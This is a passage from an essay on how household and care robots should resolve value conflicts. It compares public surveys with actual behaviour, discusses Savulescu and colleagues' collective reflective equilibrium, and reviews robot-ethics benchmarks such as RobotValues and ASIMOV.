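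Virtual reality can create urgency without putting anyone in danger. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had people drive a virtual car towards obstacles in two lanes. The drivers generally spared as many virtual people as possible. This agrees with what Bonnefon and colleagues' participants called moral, and with the direction of the result with the mice. But the drivers knew that nobody could die, and steering through a crash is a different decision from choosing which car to buy.

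These results suggest that surveys may be good at predicting the settings people choose for robots. An owner deciding in an app whether the robot may enter the bathroom is in much the same position as a person answering a vignette, because she has a short description, no time pressure and no actual fall to deal with. Surveys are probably worse at predicting whether she will be glad that the robot stayed outside when she has fallen, or angry that it came in when she had only dropped something.

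### What would a direct test look like?

A direct test would compare people's answers with their own behaviour towards a robot that faces a value conflict. The conflict would have to be real but harmless. Suppose participants spend a week in a flat with a robot and tell it not to enter the study while they are working. On the third day, someone delivers a parcel of frozen food that will spoil if it stays in the hallway. The robot can interrupt, send a message or leave the parcel where it is.

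Participants would first read about this situation and say what the robot should do. Some weeks later, the researchers would assign them at random to a robot that interrupts or one that stays out, and could observe whether people thank the robot, send it away, change its settings or stop using it. Some participants should skip the first survey, because people who have said that a robot should respect a closed door may feel obliged to behave consistently. Others should live with a human assistant who acts in the same way, to show whether any change in their judgement is specific to robots.

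Comparing the totals would not be enough, because they can match even when many people act against their answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 out of 100 people say the robot should stay out and the other 20 want it to interrupt. Later, 80 leave it on the setting that keeps it out and 20 switch to interruptions. If the 20 who switched had all said it should stay out, then the 20 who wanted interruptions must have left it on the quiet setting, and 40 people would have acted against their answers. This might not matter to a manufacturer choosing a default setting, but robots that used each owner's answers to decide how to treat them would be wrong about 40 per cent of owners.

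Existing experiments cover parts of this test. The iCub participants faced a real robot, but it only described violations. Babel and colleagues made people wait in front of a screen if they let a robot take the lift, so their choice had a small consequence for them, but the robot was on video. Salem and colleagues observed real behaviour without first asking people what they thought was right. None of these experiments asked people to judge a value conflict and then observed how the same people responded to a robot that acted on that judgement.

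The test would be expensive because each participant would need a robot for days, rather than a questionnaire for ten minutes. Using robots already in people's homes could make it cheaper. A manufacturer could ask new owners how they want the robot to handle closed doors, visitors and calls to relatives, and assign the default settings at random from options that are all safe. It could then let independent researchers see which settings owners change. Owners would have to agree to this in advance, and the researchers would need to make sure the study didn't give strangers another way to look into the home.

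## Should robots be built to do what the public accepts?

A manufacturer that knows how owners want a robot to handle closed doors and visitors must still decide whether to build it that way. Philosophers have mostly debated this question about driverless cars, because the Moral Machine experiment gave them millions of public answers to discuss. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) reject the two simplest positions: that a machine should do whatever the public prefers, and that public preferences should have no influence.

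### Why public opinion should count

In a democracy, people expect a say in the rules they live under. Savulescu and colleagues think a policy's fit with public preferences counts in its favour, although other reasons can outweigh it. An unpopular law can still be legitimate if people helped choose the lawmakers. The argument for following public preferences is strongest for robots that people cannot avoid. Someone who dislikes robot vacuum cleaners need not buy one, but a pedestrian cannot choose whether to encounter a delivery robot.

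People also have to be willing to use the robot. Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys suggest that a law making driverless cars sacrifice passengers to save more people would put off buyers. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, such a law could therefore increase road deaths. Savulescu and colleagues reply that governments can offer incentives to buy the more ethical car, or even use coercion. This is plausible for cars, which endanger other people, but hardly anyone would want a government to make an older man live with a robot he distrusts.

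The public knows things that designers don't, such as when a tactful answer is kinder than an honest one. In ordinary manners, behaviour is right mostly because people generally accept it. If everyone in a building keeps left in the hallway, a robot should keep left too. But a robot that forces a wheelchair user into the road does serious harm, which is wrong even if the whole town approves.

Ignoring the public would also leave the decision to experts, who disagree. In the classic trolley case, utilitarians, who aim for the greatest total well-being, would divert the trolley to save five people at the cost of one. Some philosophers who put duties first call that wrong, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin. Policymakers could pick whichever theory suits their prejudices. Savulescu and colleagues add that moral theories rest partly on intuitions, and that philosophers' intuitions, like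 the public's, shift with the wording of a question. Excluding the public's intuitions would let a small, unusual group impose its views on everyone else.

### Why public opinion can mislead

The philosopher John Harris, whom Savulescu and colleagues quote, calls the Moral Machine research "useless" and finds it outrageous that a survey of preferences might decide who lives and dies. Peter Singer distrusts moral intuitions more generally. He argues that they probably come from abandoned religions, warped ideas about sex, and customs that once helped groups survive.

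Savulescu and colleagues accept much of this. Large majorities once believed that women were subordinate to men, and in some trolley studies people still favour compatriots over foreigners or discriminate by race, class or disability. Majority support could not justify building such a preference into a car. Nor could it justify a home robot that watches visitors of one ethnic group more closely, even if its owner and all the neighbours approve.

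Harris's objection is weaker for most household conflicts, where nobody's life is at stake. But people can also be wrong about the facts. For example, the Chinese ratings for staying silent about a guest's allergy might reflect a mistaken belief that food allergies are mild. Before building a robot to follow those ratings, a designer should explain the danger to people and ask them again.

Opinions can also change with how a robot is described. Chen and Xie's participants were less likely to approve of a robot switching the train if they had read that engineers had programmed it, and it isn't clear which answer is the public's real view.

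Even a stable and well-informed majority may include few of the people whom the robot affects most. In Schönmann and colleagues' survey, people who needed care were much more comfortable than other respondents with a robot that helps with washing, but they made up only 9 per cent of the sample. A care home that followed the overall average might withhold a robot that its residents would be happy to have. Majority opinion may also favour a robot that harms a minority. On a narrow pavement, people who can step off the kerb may approve of a robot that traps someone who can't.

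### Public judgements as one input

Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure that gives weight to public judgements without treating them as binding. It adapts the philosopher John Rawls's method of "reflective equilibrium", in which a person adjusts their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. In the collective version, the public supplies the judgements, and the aim is a policy rather than a complete moral theory.

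In this procedure, researchers first check that the sample represents the population, that participants understood the question and had time to think, and that the answers do not depend on mood, question order or irrelevant wording. Where possible, they also compare participants' answers with their behaviour. Ideally, a citizens' jury then discusses the matter before policymakers and specialists test the remaining judgements against the main ethical theories. A judgement gains weight with each theory that supports it. If most reasonable theories reject it, the policymakers drop it, however popular it is. Public opinion has the most influence on questions where reasonable people disagree.

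For driverless cars, this procedure removes the preference for saving women over men. Kantians, who hold that everyone has equal dignity, reject this preference. So do contractualists, who ask what rule people would choose if they did not know whom the accident would involve. Utilitarians also reject it unless sex makes a reliable difference to well-being. Age is harder, since utilitarians would generally save the young, while a German government ethics commission prohibited any distinction by age. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for cases where some theories support a common intuition and others oppose it. This is a serious gap because the most difficult conflicts often take this form.

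Screening is also harder than it sounds, because people in a huge sample can answer consistently even when the question leaves out the answer most of them would choose. Savulescu and colleagues consider the Moral Machine preferences robust, partly because participants' age, sex and education barely affected their answers. But Bigman and Gray found that most people would choose to treat all the potential victims equally, which the Moral Machine didn't offer as an option.

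How people behave around robots is not always a better guide to their views, either. People followed Robinette's robot through the smoke, but this revealed little about where they think a robot should lead them.

The procedure was designed for public policy, but it can also sort findings about care and household robots. In all four of Laakasuo and colleagues' robot nurse experiments, participants judged a robot more harshly than a human for forcing medicine on a patient. Kantians would object to overriding a patient who can decide, and so would contractualists, because they might turn out to be that patient. A utilitarian might make an exception for a life-saving drug. A rule against forcing medicine on patients therefore has broad support, though the life-saving exception is open to debate.

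Li and colleagues found that participants preferred a robot witness that waits for its owner's instructions. That preference, by contrast, should not pass the screening until researchers have also asked people to imagine being the person injured in the accident.

### An owner, a patient and a guest

A designer who has decided which judgements deserve weight still has to turn them into behaviour. Suppose Clara owns a robot and lives with her father, Henry, who has fallen twice since a stroke. While she is at work, his friend Miriam visits. Clara wants the robot to film the living room so that she can check on him. Henry wants it to leave so that he can talk privately. Miriam wants it to stay because she is too frail to lift Henry if he falls, but she doesn't want it to film her. They rank the options as follows.

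| | Stay and film | Stay with the camera off | Leave the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara (owner) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Henry (patient) | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Miriam (guest) | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Majority rule produces a three-way tie if each person votes for a favourite. If they compare the options in pairs, staying with the camera off, which looks like a sensible compromise, beats each of the others by two votes to one. But the result depends on who votes. If Clara's two brothers also vote and share her ranking, filming wins by three votes to two, and Henry loses his privacy because more of his relatives voted.

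A manufacturer could follow a national majority instead. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu argue in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that referendums seem legitimate but often produce coarse results that miss the reasoning behind people's votes. A vote to let robots monitor people who fall would not show whether voters had pictured a guest in the room.

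**Personal settings.** If Clara chooses the settings, the robot films Miriam without her agreement. If Henry chooses them, the robot leaves him with someone who cannot pick him up. Settings can, however, allow for differences between people that an average hides, such as those between the reluctant and relaxed participants in Dietrich and colleagues' study of what a robot should tell visitors.

Savulescu and colleagues oppose letting owners program their own cars, because people would put their own and their families' safety ahead of everyone else's. In a home, this objection matters little for settings that affect only the person who chooses them, such as how often the robot reminds Henry to walk, but much more for settings that affect guests.

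A designer or a law can forbid some actions and let people choose among the rest. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) describes an attempt to write such rules for a virtual household with a single mother, her teenage daughter, the daughter's boyfriend, a baby and a dog. Seven teams tried to design a robot that would fetch objects ethically, but only one submitted a full entry.

That team's robot, Jeeves, acts as an extension of the mother. Only the owner of an object can have it delivered to someone, and Jeeves refuses any delivery that would create a hazard. The boyfriend cannot order alcohol, and the daughter cannot send chocolate to the baby while the dog is in the room, because chocolate could harm the dog.

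The household's objects included the mother's handgun. If ownership were the only rule, she could have Jeeves take the gun to anyone, so the hazard rule protects the others. The entry also shows how limits can favour one person. Jeeves does only what the mother would accept, so the daughter's wishes count only if the mother shares them.

For Henry, the designer might set two limits. The robot may not film visitors without their agreement, and it may not leave someone who is likely to fall unless they have a way to call for help. Henry could then choose between keeping the robot nearby with its camera off and sending it away once it has brought him an alarm button. Public judgements could help set such limits where people agree very broadly, as participants in Vanderelst and Willems's study did in opposing a robot restraining Annie.

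If the robot asks the people present for their reasons, it may find a solution that nobody has ranked. Clara wants her father, Henry, to get help if he falls. Henry wants to talk privately, and Miriam is afraid of having to lift him. The robot could wait in the hallway, out of earshot, while Henry wears the alarm button.

But asking in front of Miriam might reveal falls that Henry has kept secret from her. Nearly all of Nilgar and colleagues' participants wanted a robot to ask them in private beforehand. Asking also takes time and requires someone who can answer, so it cannot replace the limits if Henry is unconscious.

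Combining the last three methods would probably work best for this household. Fixed limits would protect Miriam and give Henry a way to get help. Within those limits, Henry should have the final say, because it is his body and his conversation. The robot could ask him about anything the settings do not cover.

### What robot planners choose, and whether they follow instructions

Settings are useful only if the robot follows them. Many newer robots decide what to do next using a vision-language model, an AI system that takes in images and text. Han and colleagues tested ten such models on RobotValues, a set of 8,707 household scenes with 59,612 possible actions. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching and crying. The robot could mop the floor, which puts safety first, or comfort her.

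The models first chose whatever action they considered most appropriate. Han and colleagues summarised the choices with Bradley-Terry scores, which turn many comparisons into one number for each value. If safety has strength *a* and privacy has strength *b*, the formula is:

Probability that the model chooses safety over privacy = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Suppose a scene offers one action for safety, one for privacy and one for efficiency, and the model picks safety. This counts as one win for safety over privacy and one over efficiency, but doesn't show how privacy compares with efficiency. A computer then finds the strengths of the values that best fit all the wins and losses. If safety has a strength of 3 and privacy has 1, the model is expected to choose safety in 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75 per cent, of comparisons between them.

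Across the models, safety and accommodation tended to score high, while privacy and the security of sensitive information scored low. As in a vignette study, these scores depend on how much is at stake in the scenes. For example, a benchmark with wet floors and unlocked diaries would produce a different ranking of values from one with dusty shelves and bathroom cameras.

The researchers then told the models which value to prioritise. When this matched the value behind a model's default choice, the models picked a suitable action in 65.3 to 79.7 per cent of cases. When it conflicted with the default, they did so in only 13.4 to 24.6 per cent. Choosing at random would have succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and six of the ten models did worse. Part of the gap comes from the test's design, since a model that ignored the instruction and repeated its default would always succeed in the first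 case and always fail in the second. Still, an owner who told one of these models to put privacy first might notice little change in its choices.

Even when the models could correctly identify which value an action served, they chose a suitable action only 15.9 to 29.3 per cent of the time. They therefore had trouble following the instruction as well as understanding it.

Han and colleagues further trained one small model on part of RobotValues, and its success in conflicting cases rose from about 18 to 78 per cent on scenes it had not seen. However, the same process produced both the training and test scenes, so the model may have learned how that process labels actions. On a separate test about values in written replies, the model improved only from 48.0 to 53.5 per cent. Most of the ten models were also small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so larger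 ones may follow instructions better.

AI models also made almost everything in the benchmark, including the scenes, the actions, the images and the invented reactions of the people in each scene. The models then used these reactions to label the value each action served, and some of the labels were based on the ten household norms from the survey by Li and colleagues. Two of the researchers checked samples of the automatic filtering, and one spent about 30 hours looking through the images, but no members of the public said what the robot should do.

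RobotValues therefore cannot show whether the models agree with the public. Han and colleagues find the low privacy scores concerning because earlier research shows that people care about privacy in the home. That is a reason to investigate, but people who care about privacy might still want the robot to mop up the water first. Asking a representative sample of the public to judge a few hundred of these scenes would show whether the models undervalue privacy or agree with most people.

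### Constitutions and human ratings

Google DeepMind has used human ratings to test robots' decisions, mainly about danger. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues used AI to write "constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary language that guide a robot's AI model. Their ASIMOV benchmark draws on robot images and hospital injury reports. With the best generated constitution, a model's answers matched the benchmark's labels 84.3 per cent of the time, more often than with human-written rules or none. The researchers favour constitutions because people can read and change them.

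One part of ASIMOV comes from science fiction. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used an AI model to recall decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 works, including films, novels and some scientific books, and to write alternative actions for each decision. Three people then labelled 264 answers to 51 questions as desirable, undesirable or neutral.

All three gave the same label to 189 answers, or about 72 per cent. If they had voted at random in the same overall proportions, they would all have agreed on about 25 per cent. At least two agreed on 99.6 per cent of answers, but this figure would be high even with random voting, because only 6 of the 792 votes were "neutral", and when three people choose between two labels, at least two must agree.

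The main results use only the unanimous answers, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge are probably the easier ones. On these, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels 79.4 per cent of the time without a constitution and up to 95.8 per cent with one. The real improvement is probably smaller, because with a constitution the model had the easier task of deciding whether an answer broke a rule. The team also tried 182 constitutions on the same questions, so the best score is partly due to luck.

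A one-line constitution, "Do what is best for humanity", scored 91.0 per cent. When the researchers told the model to swap good and bad, that score fell to 44.4 per cent, while a constitution with 128 heavily amended rules still scored 92.3. But the longer constitution runs to more than 309,000 characters, about the length of a novel, and few owners would read it before deciding whether to trust their robot. This weakens the argument that constitutions keep a robot's values open to public scrutiny.

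*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, which has a larger set of human labels. Five people rated each text scenario and video. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's case in his mouth, and the robot tells her. The raters judged which injury was most likely, how severe it would be and whether the robot's action would reduce the risk.

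| Part of ASIMOV-2.0 | What people judged | Agreement required | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries (text) | Type and severity of injury, effect of an action | Researchers removed items with low agreement | 319 |
| Injuries (video) | Risk, and the last moment to prevent the injury | 60%, with similar timings | 287 |
| Physical limits (images) | Whether an object breaks a rule, such as a weight limit | 80% | 164 |

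Removing disputed items makes sense here, because a test of whether a robot recognises danger needs correct answers. In a value conflict, however, a designer also needs to know about the disagreement. If half of the raters thought it acceptable for the robot to film Miriam and half didn't, that would be a reason to give people a choice, but a benchmark built this way would discard the question. Three or five raters are also too few to show how opinion varies between countries or between patients and relatives.

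The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests something closer to the fourth method in Henry's living room. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether a robot's planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a human for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help would be valuable in a home, but uncertainty about a task is different from a conflict between people. A robot could be certain that it can film Henry safely and never ask whether he minds.
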